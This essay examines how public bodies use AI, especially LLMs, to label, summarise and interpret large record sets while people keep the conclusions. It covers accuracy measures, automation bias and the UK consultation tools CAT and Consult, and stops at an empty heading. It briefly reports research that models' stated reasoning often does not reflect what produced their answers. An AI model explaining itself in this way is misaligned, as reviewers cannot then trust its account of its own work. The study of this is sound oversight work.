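# Using AI to Analyse Large Volumes of Data in Public Services While People Draw the Conclusions

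## The stages between raw records and a conclusion

Automated analysis of public records is the use of software, much of it now built on artificial intelligence (AI), to analyse more material than a public body's staff could read. Medicines regulators apply it to reports of side effects, police forces to the contents of seized phones, government departments to responses to public consultations, and welfare agencies to case files and payment records. These bodies usually say that people still draw the conclusions. A conclusion is a finding or decision that someone must answer for, such as the cause of an outbreak, the name of a suspect, a recommendation to a minister or a decision to remove a child from home.

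Several stages of work lie between the raw records and that point, and what the assurance means depends on which of them a machine performs. The idea of considering each stage separately comes from research on how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave designers a framework for choosing which functions of a system to automate and how far, and warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Their model has four components, which *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) lists as information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, divide policymaking into collecting information, interpreting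 it, synthesising it and drafting the policy. Neither scheme quite fits an office with thirty thousand documents and one analyst, where "analysis" covers finding a document, labelling it and summarising it. These tasks go wrong in different ways, so it helps to count six stages.

### One inquiry in six stages

Suppose more patients than usual are returning to a hospital within a week of going home. Its managers ask an analyst to find out why and what to do about it.

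The analyst first collects two years of patients' feedback forms and the admission records, about 30,000 documents in all. Anyone can check the collection against a list of what it should contain and find, for example, that a month is missing from one ward. This check cannot detect feedback that was never written down, such as that of patients who were too ill to fill in a form or could not write in the language it came in.

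The next stage is finding the relevant responses. A search matches the forms to the admission records and pulls out 1,000 written responses from patients who came back within the week. A colleague checks the search by reading some of the 1,000 to see whether they belong. Finding what the search missed takes more effort, because the colleague has to read a sample of the 29,000 documents it left out.

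In the labelling stage, a model sorts the 1,000 responses by theme: no transport home, unclear instructions about medicines, no visit from the community nurse. Each category it assigns is called a machine label. A person can read the same response and judge whether the label fits. Two careful readers will sometimes disagree, for example over whether "nobody explained anything to me" counts as a complaint about medicines, but both can refer to the same few lines of text.

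Once the responses are labelled, the analyst wants a one-page summary of what patients wrote about their medicines. A reviewer, meaning whoever checks the machine's output, can trace each sentence of the summary back to the responses. It is much harder to check what the summary leaves out, because that requires reading all the responses, which the summary is meant to spare people from doing.

The inquiry first produces a conclusion at the interpreting stage. About a tenth of the returning patients complain of unclear instructions, but the instructions may not be why they returned. Patients who take many medicines tend to be sicker, so they might have returned however good the leaflet was, and they also had more instructions to be confused by. To separate the two explanations, the analyst needs to know what patients who stayed well wrote about their instructions, and the search at the second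 stage left those patients out. No record contains the answer, so the analyst has to argue for one and defend it.

The last stage is deciding what to do. The managers can rewrite the leaflet, pay for a pharmacist to see every patient before discharge, or open a disciplinary case against the head of a ward. This choice involves questions of money and fairness that the managers cannot answer from the feedback forms.

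A person can therefore check the outputs of collecting, finding and labelling against a record, and can partly check summaries this way, whereas interpreting and deciding produce conclusions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes the same distinction using the example of a photograph. Confirming that the photograph shows a person driving, as labelled, takes a reviewer less time than judging whether it shows an offence. According to research reviewed in *Towards a criteria-based approach*, people also find it harder to spot and correct a machine's errors as the task becomes more complex.

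In practice, two things make it hard to separate analysis from conclusions. First, the wording of a label can contain a conclusion. Any reader can check the label "mentions medicines", but "at risk of neglect" on a family's file works much like a finding. Second, early stages limit what later ones can reach, as happened when the hospital's search removed the patients who stayed well. EDPS notes that even when a system only gives recommendations, what the user sees already reflects earlier steps and choices inside the system. A manager who reads the one-page summary and then decides freely is still choosing among the explanations left after four earlier stages.

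### Narrow and general-purpose models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a model or system for one specific task or a few very similar ones, and general-purpose AI as one that can perform a variety of tasks. For a reviewer, it is more useful to distinguish the two by their output.

A narrow model can return only a limited kind of output. At the hospital, one model might return yes or no for whether a response concerns medicines, another a number for a patient's risk of readmission, and another a match between two records that seem to belong to the same person. This limit lets developers test the model on records where they know the right answer and report how often it errs. The output can still lead people to a conclusion, as when a caseworker treats a risk score of 8 out of 10 as a reason to act.

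General-purpose models, of which the large language model (LLM) is the most common type, produce text. An LLM builds its reply from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Fourie and colleagues explain that the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. Because the model selects tokens by sampling, the same input can produce different replies. Fourie and colleagues compare an LLM to a calculator, except that a calculator returns the correct number and an LLM returns a plausible continuation of a text. That continuation is very often true, but when it contains an invented source or figure, the error can be hard to notice because the prose around it is just as fluent.

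If the analyst instructs an LLM to pick one theme from a fixed list, the output is a machine label, which the hospital can test just as it would test a narrow model's label. The tools that governments use to sort consultation replies depend on such labels. If the analyst instead types "why are our patients coming back, and what should we do?", the same model returns an interpretation and a recommendation. It may or may not have done any finding, labelling and summarising first, and its reply need not show which. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that a system may automate a single step or an entire task, and may do so to a different degree at each step. With a general-purpose model, the wording of a request can determine which steps are automated, and how far, without anyone having decided this.

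### Measuring machine labels

To find out how good the labels are, the hospital needs a reference set, which is a set of records that people have coded themselves. Suppose staff read all 1,000 responses and find that 100 mention unclear instructions about medicines. The machine applies that label to 120 responses, and staff agree with it on 80 of them.

| | Staff: theme present | Staff: theme absent | Total |
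|---|---|---|---|
| Machine applies the label | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Machine does not apply it | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the machine finds. If it finds 80 of 100, recall is 0.80. Precision is the share of the machine's labels that are right. If 80 of its 120 labels are right, precision is 0.67. Either figure alone is easy to inflate. If there were 1,000 responses, a machine that put the label on every one would reach a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.10.

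For that reason researchers often report the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1, which is the harmonic mean of the two figures, is 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so the machine that labels everything gets an F1 of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.55.

Someone writing a press release would probably report the overall agreement rate instead. The machine and the staff agree on 940 of the 1,000 responses (the 80 that both labelled and the 860 that neither did), or 94%. The figure is correct, but it makes the machine look better than it is, because nearly all of the agreement concerns responses that have nothing to do with medicines. Whenever a theme is rare, software can reach a high agreement rate without detecting it. Here, software that never applied the label would agree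 with the staff on 900 responses, or 90%, and would find none of the responses about medicines.

Cohen's kappa removes the free part. The psychologist Jacob Cohen published it in 1960 as a measure of agreement between two people who sort the same items into categories. The first step is to ask how often the two would agree if each handed out labels at random while keeping to their usual rate. The staff apply the label to 10% of responses and the machine to 12%, so both would say yes by chance on 1.2% of responses (0.10 × 0.12) and both would say no on 79.2% (0.90 × 0.88). Chance agreement is therefore 80.4%. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could have achieved beyond it:

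kappa = (0.94 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The software that never applies the label scores 0. If the theme had been common, with 500 responses mentioning it, the same 60 errors would have left raw agreement at 94%, but kappa would have been 0.88.

There is no general rule for whether 0.69 is good enough. One widely used scale labels anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but its inventors gave no evidence for the cut-offs, and kappa also varies with how rare the category is and how many categories there are. A better benchmark is how well two members of staff agree on the same responses. If their kappa is around 0.7, the machine disagrees with a person about as much as a second person would, and aiming much higher may mean making it imitate one reader's habits. Precision and recall hide disagreement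 between staff because both are calculated as if the staff were always right.

Many agencies search for something much rarer than a complaint about medicines. The base rate is the proportion of all the cases searched that are of the kind sought. A flag is an output that picks out a person, record or pattern for human attention. When the base rate is very low, even a machine that is seldom wrong about any single case can raise more false flags than true ones, because there are so many ordinary cases it could wrongly flag. A precision figure from a setting where fraud is common will therefore not hold where fraud is rare, even if the machine has not changed.

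### The person in the loop

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person reviews, amends or approves a machine's output before anyone acts on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and intervenes in exceptions, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. An analyst who approves each of the 1,000 labels is in the loop, unlike one who looks over the monthly totals.

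Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a definition that covers errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine did not detect it, and errors of commission, where they follow the machine when it is wrong. Experienced people make both errors too, though beginners may be the most affected. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion on screen was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

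Both ideas are relevant to what a public body is promising when it says that a person checks the output. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises developers for offering the human in the loop as reassurance without enough examination of what the oversight consists of. EDPS goes further, arguing that a decision is in effect automated, whoever signs it, if the operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it.

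Even a reviewer with no automation bias can correct only the responses they read. If the hospital's reviewer reads the 120 responses with the medicines label and removes all 40 mistakes, precision rises from 0.67 to 1. Recall stays at 0.80, because the 20 responses that the machine missed are among the 880 that nobody asked the reviewer to read. If those 20 came mostly from patients who write in a second language, for example, the hospital would still have a skewed picture after the review, but would trust it more.

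Evaluating any system of this kind therefore means asking at which stages automated analysis helps, and by how much, once someone has measured its errors. It also means asking what human review adds, by counting the errors that reviewers catch, the errors they miss and the correct outputs they make worse.

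## Deciding which stages to automate

A public body that has split an inquiry into stages can ask four questions about each one before giving it to a machine:

- Does a right answer exist?
- Can a person check the output for less than it costs to do the work?
- Whom would an error harm?
- Can anyone undo the harm?

For practical purposes, a right answer exists when careful people who read the same material mostly agree, as they usually do about a label. They agree less on whether a summary of a 400-page file contains everything important, because that depends on what the reader needs it for. If staff cannot agree on the right output, they cannot build a reference set to measure how often the machine is wrong.

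Automating a stage saves time only if checking the machine's output is quicker than doing the work by hand. Suppose 30,000 people reply to a consultation and each reply takes a minute to label. Staff would need 500 hours to label them all, but in ten hours they could read a random 600 and estimate how often the machine's labels are wrong. But if a social worker needs three hours to read a family's file and just as long to check a machine's summary of it, the summary saves her no time unless she cuts the check short, and in ten minutes she could check very little.

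Errors also differ in how much harm they do and whether they can be corrected. One wrong label among 30,000 barely changes a count, and a department can usually correct the count before ministers act on it. A wrong statement in a family's file can change what happens to a child. A benefits office can repay money it wrongly withheld, but it cannot reverse an eviction that happened in the meantime.

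| Job | Does a right answer exist? | Is checking cheaper than doing? | Whom would an error harm? | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling consultation replies by theme | Mostly, since readers can compare the same few lines | Yes, by reading a random sample | Groups whose views the count understates | Usually, by recounting before the decision |
| Summarising a family's file for a supervisor | For each statement, yes; for what to include, no | Only for what the summary states | One child or parent | Sometimes not |
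| Judging whether a job-training scheme worked | Yes, but the scheme's own documents may not contain it | Rarely, since a proper check is a new evaluation | People who lose a useful scheme or pay for a useless one | Slowly, if anyone notices |

These answers suggest dividing the work differently in each case. A machine can label the replies, as governments' consultation tools do, if staff check a sample. It can find and quote passages from the family's file, while the social worker decides which matter. For the training scheme, it can collect earlier evaluations, but an analyst has to work out what caused the results.

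### Why checking an analysis can mean redoing it

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that checking a general-purpose model's output often takes people at least as much effort as doing the work themselves. Both study policing at the University of Leeds, and their paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

Human review may work for narrow models because developers have already measured their error rate. An officer who receives a risk score considers whether it makes sense given information the model lacked, such as the suspect having been in hospital that week. She does not check the model's calculations.

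If a police force asks a general-purpose model such as an LLM to draw together ten witness statements, the model writes the analysis that an officer would otherwise have written. No agreed standard exists for assessing this analysis. The model can leave out a relevant statement or give one too much weight, so the analysis can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. To find such an error, the officer must either know the correct analysis already, in which case she did not need the model, or work it out from the statements, which is the work the model was supposed to save her. Relins and Birks conclude that a force can save the promised time only to the extent that it relaxes the promised oversight.

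Relins and Birks argue that the officer cannot rely on the model's explanation of its answer to save effort, because the model generates the explanation in the same way as the answer. They cite research in which models' stated reasoning often did not reflect what had determined the output. Good writing is not a guide to good analysis either. They cite a study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) of 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

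Many official frameworks deal with this by requiring close scrutiny only for "high-stakes" uses. Relins and Birks object that the stakes depend on who uses the output later. A supervisor might rely on a summary of an incident report, produced for administrative convenience, to decide whether to escalate a concern about a child's safety. The officer who requested the summary may never learn of that decision. A public body therefore has to consider the possible harm from every use staff might make of an output, including uses it did not foresee when it bought the tool.

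Relins and Birks suggest treating all of policing as high-stakes. That avoids arguments about which tasks qualify, but it puts a draft press notice in the same class as a custody decision. A force could instead mark summaries as unchecked and require anyone making a decision about a person to open the original report.

### Checks that cost less than the work

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a maze. Finding a way through may take a long search, but if a machine draws a path, anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld argue that an AI system's explanation improves people's decisions only if it makes the answer easy to verify.

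Fok and Weld support this with a list of 29 tests in which people made decisions with AI advice and an explanation. In five tests, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. The pair did no better than the stronger of the two alone in 21 of these, and in the remaining three it also succeeded without the explanation. The pattern is only suggestive, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and the successes came from tasks such as mazes and quiz questions. They also say that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever explanation the AI gives.

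Some tasks in public services are like the maze. If a machine reports that a family moved house in March and quotes the entry, a social worker can confirm it in seconds. But if it reports that the file contains no earlier referral, there is no entry to quote, so she has to search the file. The maze has the same limit, because finding that one path crosses a wall does not prove that no other path exists.

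Links to sources are the usual way to make an LLM's text checkable, but they only help if readers open them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which participants rarely did. Research reviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggests that people may engage more with evidence shown beside the claim, for instance in a drop-down box. The same review describes a study in which sources made people more confident in their answers, but this doesn't mean that they checked the sources. Readers who open a link must still check the claim against the page, because a relevant page can fail to support it. For this reason, *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a test of 14 LLMs, separately scores whether links work, whether the pages are relevant and whether they support the claims.

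Links also don't show which sentences are most likely to be wrong, as *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out. Highlighting can direct a reader's attention. In an experiment in *HoT* (2025), people judged LLM answers to arithmetic and reading questions about 15 seconds faster when the supporting facts were highlighted, but they were also more likely to accept the answer, which helps only when the answer is right. Neither links nor highlights can draw attention to something the summary leaves out.

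Sampling is a stronger reply to Relins and Birks, at least for work in large batches. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) gives an example from race-blind charging, in which prosecutors work from documents with details such as names and race removed. An LLM checked 4,879 documents for such details, and a human reviewer checked 103 of them, about 2%, so that the researchers could correct the overall results. The reviewer could check so few because the aim was to estimate a rate. Sampling does not identify which of the unread documents contain errors, and it can miss rare errors. Even if a simple random sample of 103 documents contained no errors, the error rate could plausibly be nearly 3%, or about 140 documents in a set of 4,879.

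A reviewer can instead concentrate on the outputs that seem least certain. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) tests this on interview transcripts. One LLM coded each sentence and stated its confidence, and an auditor checked only some of the codes. The method kept the error rate close to the chosen target while saving part of the auditing work. However, the auditor was an LLM (GPT-5.2) standing in for a person, so the test does not show how many errors a human auditor would have caught.

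An earlier test by Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2024) is one of the better counter-examples. In *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, they asked GPT-4o to label each police narrative ten times for signs of problems such as homelessness. When all ten labels were negative, they matched the human label in at least 98.9% of cases, so staff could leave out most of those narratives and read the rest.

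This result fits poorly with the rule that Relins and Birks now propose, which treats any system that uses a general-purpose model at any step as general-purpose, however narrow its task looks. They have good reason for caution, because a supplier can update the model and make the old error rate out of date. But limiting the model to a few permitted answers made its errors measurable again, so their argument is much stronger against using a model for open-ended analysis than against using one to assign labels.

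### Testing LLMs on policy documents and policy effects

Two experiments from 2026 show how the difficulty changes between labelling a document and interpreting what a policy did.

The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, run a survey of science and innovation policies called the STIP Compass. Experts in each country describe every policy initiative and choose codes for it from fixed lists. In *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o for this work on 845 initiatives from six countries. The model read the web pages that the experts had cited and chose codes for policy instruments, such as tax relief, and for target groups and themes. A second copy of the model then checked whether the text supported each response.

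The model's codes overlapped with the experts' for 85% of initiatives on instruments, 84% on themes and 95% on target groups. These are not accuracy rates, because an initiative counted as a match if the model and the expert shared at least one code. The model also had more chances to match because it assigned more codes, with 2,336 for instruments against the experts' 1,281. Even if it had reproduced all the experts' instrument codes, 1,055 of its own would have had no counterpart. Its precision measured against the experts is therefore at most 55% for instruments and, by the same calculation, 63% for themes. Some of the extra codes may be right, since experts can overlook things, but somebody would have to read the documents to find out.

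Agreement was highest for clearly defined codes, such as tax relief for firms that invest in research, and lowest for vague ones, such as "public research debates". It fell further when the model wrote its own text. GPT-4o compared the model's accounts of initiatives' objectives with the expert's and found no overlap in about 36% of cases. Cole and colleagues think this reflects different emphases, because the model tended to describe procedures from the page and experts tended to describe wider aims.

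They recommend that the model fill in a draft for experts to correct. Judging by these results, the experts would spend much of their time deciding which surplus codes to delete, and the experiment did not measure how long that takes. The experts would also have to supply what the web pages lack, since between 25% and 47% of initiatives in each country had no link or too little text for the model to use.

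Interpreting a policy's effects is a different kind of task, because the answer is often not in the documents. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 policies whose effects researchers had already measured, sorted by whether the finding was obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. In one counter-intuitive case, Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. Each model answered questions about every policy in five wordings, ten times per wording, for a total of 8,000 answers.

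The models were right 79.6% of the time, but that average includes 14 yes-or-no questions to which the correct answer was always no. They scored 98.7% on those and 69.3% on the other 26, where they had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change.

The models did worst on two counter-intuitive policies. They were right 39% of the time about the day-care fines and 38% about American laws that let people carry concealed handguns, which the study behind the question found to increase violent crime (some researchers dispute this). Counter-intuitive policies as a group were no harder, though. The models answered 69% of the directional questions about them correctly, compared with 68.2% for obvious policies. When He asked the models to reason step by step, accuracy rose by 26.7 percentage points on obvious policies but only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. He suggests that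 this is because the reasoning starts from the same intuition that produces the wrong answer.

The wording of the questions may also help explain why the models did so poorly on obvious policies. He asked what would have happened if the policy had not existed, so a model that overlooked the "not" would give the reverse of the right answer.

Accuracy depended heavily on the model and on the question. On directional questions about counter-intuitive policies, GPT-5.2 scored 94.5% and the older GPT-4.1 scored 43.2%. Across all directional questions, accuracy fell from 72% with plain wording to 34.2% when the question mentioned that some analysts saw no effect. An official who includes a minister's opinion in the question could influence the answer in the same way.

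A reviewer would find it hard to catch these errors. The models tended to repeat the same mistake, so taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive directional questions only from 69% to 71.9%. Asking again helped to identify doubtful police labels, but it would reveal few of the errors here. People's intuitions were no better. Three annotators with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine predicted the results of all 40 policies without seeing the answers, and got between 63% and 65% right. A reviewer needs the evaluation itself to correct the model. The policies tested had well-known evaluations, which were probably in the models' training data, whereas a department is more likely to ask about a scheme that nobody has evaluated. GPT-5.2's high score may not carry over to such schemes.

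### Pausing deployment or setting conditions

Relins and Birks want police forces to use a narrow model wherever one can do the job, and to record the reason when they choose a general-purpose one. They also call for a pause on the operational use of general-purpose models in policing until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks. An independent body would decide when the evidence was sufficient, require new tests when a model changed, and suspend a model's use if the evidence no longer held. They want the pause first because they expect forces to struggle to withdraw a tool once they have paid for it and staff depend on it.

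Fourie and colleagues argue for going ahead under conditions. Their CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency), also published in July 2026, allow LLMs in every part of policymaking, from collecting information to drafting. Under these principles, policymakers should choose what the model does and stay able to do the work without it. They should check its output against the original sources before relying on it, and name a person who answers for each decision. They should look elsewhere for the views of groups that the training data under-represents, and disclose how they used the model, in more detail if it contributed to the substance than if it only corrected the grammar.

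The principles appear in a short policy brief, which contains no experiment and does not address the time and effort that checking takes. According to Relins and Birks, the checking needed for rigour uses up the time saved. An office that checks every claim in a long synthesis against the sources, as the principle of rigour requires, may therefore gain little from the model. Staying able to work without the model does, however, address part of Relins and Birks's worry about tools that forces cannot give up.

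The two papers are also about different kinds of work. Many people usually handle a policy draft before it affects anyone, whereas a police summary can influence a decision about someone the same day, so a pause is easier to justify in policing. But a pause can also harm people, for example if a report about a child at risk waits in a queue that a machine could have sorted. Relins and Birks would end the pause once there was enough evidence about specific police tasks, which could come much sooner for some tasks than for others. If a force repeated their 2024 labelling test on its own records with the model it meant to use, it could learn whether labelling was ready to be automated, but almost nothing about whether the same model could safely summarise a case.

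## Sorting thousands of written responses into themes

When a UK government department proposes a change, such as new rules for booking driving tests, it usually invites the public to comment. Before officials can use the written comments, someone has to work out which points people raised and which replies contain each one. Social researchers call this thematic analysis. They read a sample of the replies, often 100 to 200, agree on a list of themes, and then read the rest and mark the themes in each reply. According to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), this work typically takes more than half of a consultation's budget and can last months.

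The department built CAT with the Alan Turing Institute, a national AI research institute, and has used it on about 200,000 responses. A second tool, Consult, comes from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a government team that builds software for other departments. i.AI is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

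### From replies to counted themes

Both tools begin by proposing themes. CAT sends the replies in batches to Google's Gemini models, along with the question and some background on the policy, and repeats this several times. Each run stands in for a separate analyst and receives the replies in a new random order, because LLMs can overlook material depending on where it sits in a long text. The runs produce many near-duplicate themes, which further LLM calls merge into a single list. CAT also lists what the department calls "golden insights", points that only a few people made but that could matter to policy. Consult instead uses topic modelling, a way of finding subjects that recur across many texts, to produce a long list of candidate themes, which it then condenses (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025, *Consult Evaluation*).

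People then review the list. CAT's reviewers read a random sample of replies and delete, reword, merge, split or add themes. Users reported spending an average of 160 minutes on this for every 100 replies they read.

Next, LLMs identify which of the approved themes each reply mentions. CAT does this by majority vote, keeping a theme only if more than half of the runs assign it. If three runs each mislabelled one reply in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be wrong on about three replies in a hundred. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes, as they did in He's questions about policy effects. The department found that voting improved the labels, especially the ranking of themes by frequency.

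Finally, officials study the counts, read some of the replies, choose quotations and write the report that goes to ministers.

### How many replies a person has to read

The driving-test consultation received an average of 25,600 replies per question, more than anyone can read. CAT's reviewers therefore need to know how many they must read to be reasonably sure that the list isn't missing a main theme.

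Suppose one person in twenty makes a certain point. The chance that a randomly chosen reply does not mention it is 0.95, and the chance that none of *n* replies mentions it is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 59 replies. But a consultation has many themes, and the reviewer wants to see all of them. If there are 15, each raised by one person in twenty and independently of the others, the chance of seeing every theme at least once is

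(1 − 0.95ⁿ)¹⁵

This reaches 95% at 111 replies. The total number of replies hardly matters, provided that it is much larger than the sample.

The Department for Transport reached a similar answer by simulating 200,000 consultations with different numbers of replies and themes. For each one, it recorded whether a random sample of a given size contained at least 95% of the themes. It then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several inputs, and turned it into a calculator for staff. For 5,000 replies and 15 themes, with the rarest theme in 5% of replies and no more than five themes in any reply, the calculator gives a sample size of 120.

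The department describes the method as Bayesian updating, which means starting with an estimate, called a prior, and revising it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Here the calculator supplies the prior, but reviewers revise it by judgement. If the first 120 replies contain themes that CAT missed, the reviewers keep reading until they find no new ones. Nobody calculates a new probability at the end, so the 95% describes the plan for the review more than its result.

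It also depends on the assumption that every main theme appears in at least 5% of replies, a threshold the department took from a market research firm. A reviewer who reads 120 replies has about a 9% chance of never seeing a point that 2% of people made, and about a 30% chance of never seeing one that 1% made. In the driving-test consultation, 1% is about 256 people per question. The golden insights are supposed to cover such points, but CAT generates those too, so the reviewer may well miss a rare point that CAT overlooks.

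The calculation also assumes that a reviewer who comes across a theme will recognise it. A theme at the 5% threshold appears about six times in 120 replies. A reviewer working without a list of themes might notice the pattern, but one who already has a plausible list could file the six replies under the nearest existing heading.

In Consult's first live test, staff saw three example replies for each theme. i.AI later raised the number to ten at their request. Staff can use such examples to spot a theme that is badly named or too broad, but cannot use them to find a missing theme, because the tool chose them to illustrate the themes it had already found. Staff could also check the longer list of candidate themes, but this helps only if the missing theme was on it.

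### CAT's blind and live results

The Department for Transport tested CAT in two ways. In blind evaluations, people coded the reference set without seeing CAT's output. In non-blind evaluations, which the department ran during live pilots, people corrected CAT's output and the corrected version served as the reference.

| | Blind tests | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| **Theme list** | 11 questions | 32 questions |
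| Recall | 75% | 90% |
| Precision | 50% | 91% |
| **Labels on replies** | 11 questions, 9,098 replies | 7 questions, 720 replies |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

In the blind tests, CAT found about 124 of the 165 themes that people had found. Half of the themes CAT listed matched none of theirs. The department suggests that some of these were real themes that people had missed or thought minor, and that others may have been invented. It could not tell how many there were of each kind because it used an LLM to compare the lists, and that LLM had an F1 of only 0.8 when the department checked it against human judgements.

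In the blind test of labels, people supplied the themes, so CAT did not have to work from its own list with a quarter of the themes missing. Errors in listing themes and in applying them can compound. In an earlier test that the department cites, Francis and colleagues (2024) had LLMs label responses using LLM-written themes and compared the results with a human analysis. The best F1 score was 0.45. In practice, CAT's users correct the theme list before CAT applies it, which should avoid much of this loss.

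The live results are higher on every measure. One possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point, which here was the list or labels CAT had already supplied. Another is that the department ran the two kinds of test on different material.

The two tests of labelling had no questions in common. Eight of the 11 blind questions came from exercises in which crowd workers, people paid online for small tasks, both wrote the replies and labelled them. Hurried labelling would lower CAT's score even where CAT was right. On the other three questions, which the department's own researchers coded, CAT's blind F1 averaged 0.82, so poor reference labels might explain about 7 of the 18 points between the blind score of 0.75 and the live score of 0.93. The department had also upgraded the models by the time of the driving-test pilot, which supplied six of the seven live questions.

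That leaves 11 points, and anchoring seems to explain some of them, judging by the precision figures. On the questions that the department's researchers coded, about 18% of CAT's labels matched none that the researchers had chosen themselves. In the live pilots, where reviewers saw the labels first, they removed only about 4%. Reviewers may keep a plausible label that they would not have thought to add. Some reviewers complained that CAT would "read too much between the lines", so they were not approving everything.

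Agreement between people also hints at anchoring. On one live question, from a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine, two social researchers who labelled a sample of the replies reached a kappa of 0.75 with each other, while CAT and a researcher correcting its labels reached 0.92. Only one blind-test question allows the same comparison, and there the order was reversed, with 0.77 between the two researchers and 0.60 between CAT and a researcher. Each sample had only 50 replies, so the results cannot show the size of any anchoring effect. On the crowd workers' questions, CAT agreed with each worker slightly more than the workers agreed with one another. The department's claim that CAT performs about as well as human experts therefore rests mostly on comparisons with crowd workers.

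Only one consultation, the call for ideas on a national transport strategy, has theme-list results from both the blind tests and the live pilot. CAT's recall there averaged about 75% on three questions in the blind tests and 84% on 19 questions in the live pilot, a smaller gap than the one between the overall figures. Much of the remaining rise in the overall live figure comes from the consultations on driving tests and ports, where recall was 100% because reviewers added no themes. The ports result is fairly good evidence, since there were only about 34 replies per question and staff read them all. The driving-test result is weaker evidence because reviewers read a small sample with CAT's list beside them. Themes that both CAT and the reviewers missed do not lower live recall.

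The department also says that, with human review, the probability of finding every main theme approaches 100%. That follows from the assumptions in its sampling model, and no test has confirmed it. The department could separate anchoring from the other explanations by asking researchers who have not seen CAT's labels to recode the 720 live replies. If their labels agreed with CAT's about as well as the reviewers' corrected labels did, anchoring would have had little effect.

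### Making the check on labels optional

The department requires staff to review the theme list but lets them decide whether to review the labels. It reasons that staff time is limited and that a theme missing from the list cannot be counted, whereas a few wrong labels seldom change the overall results. It also argues that consultation counts are only rough indications, so small errors do little harm, and that staff see confidence intervals around each percentage.

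Checking the theme list first makes sense, but the confidence intervals are a poor reason to skip checking the labels. CAT calculates them by bootstrapping, which means it draws replies at random from the labelled data, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as in the original set, then recounts the themes. It does this 1,000 times. The resulting interval shows how much a percentage would vary with a different set of replies, assuming the labels are correct. If CAT found that 2,000 of 10,000 replies, or 20%, mentioned cost, the interval would run from about 19.2% to 20.8%. But if a quarter of those labels were wrong and CAT had missed no replies about cost, the true figure would be 15%, far outside the interval. Collecting more replies would narrow the interval without making the labels more accurate.

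The department had hoped to use the LLM's uncertainty, measured by the probability it gives to each word of its output. But the models gave every label a probability close to 1, including labels that human reviewers thought wrong. The department may in future look at how much the voting runs disagree, which could direct reviewers to the doubtful replies.

In past consultations, CAT's blind F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 depending on the question, and small changes to its instructions or a new version of the model could alter its output. A team starting a new consultation therefore cannot know where in that range its labels will fall unless it checks some. Wrong labels can distort the counts, and they can also cause the officials writing the report to miss an unusual argument if they open only the replies labelled with its theme.

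Errors could also affect some people more than others, such as those who write in a second language. The department compared CAT's accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language, and found no consistent or sizeable differences. But it tested only three questions, answered by people recruited online. Only seven respondents had no formal qualifications and 11 were aged 70 or over. These groups were too small to analyse, although their replies might be among those an LLM is most likely to misread. The comparison also did not cover the theme list, which could be biased too.

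At the median pace of Consult's reviewers in Scotland, 23 seconds per reply, a person could check 100 labelled replies in roughly 40 minutes to an hour. Labelling the replies from scratch would take longer, but it would avoid anchoring the reviewer to the AI's labels, and it would still be a small part of a consultation on which the department expects to save 50 to 70% of the cost. A blind sample of this kind should be compulsory. It would also give the team a basis for correcting biased counts.

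### What reviewers changed in Consult's labels

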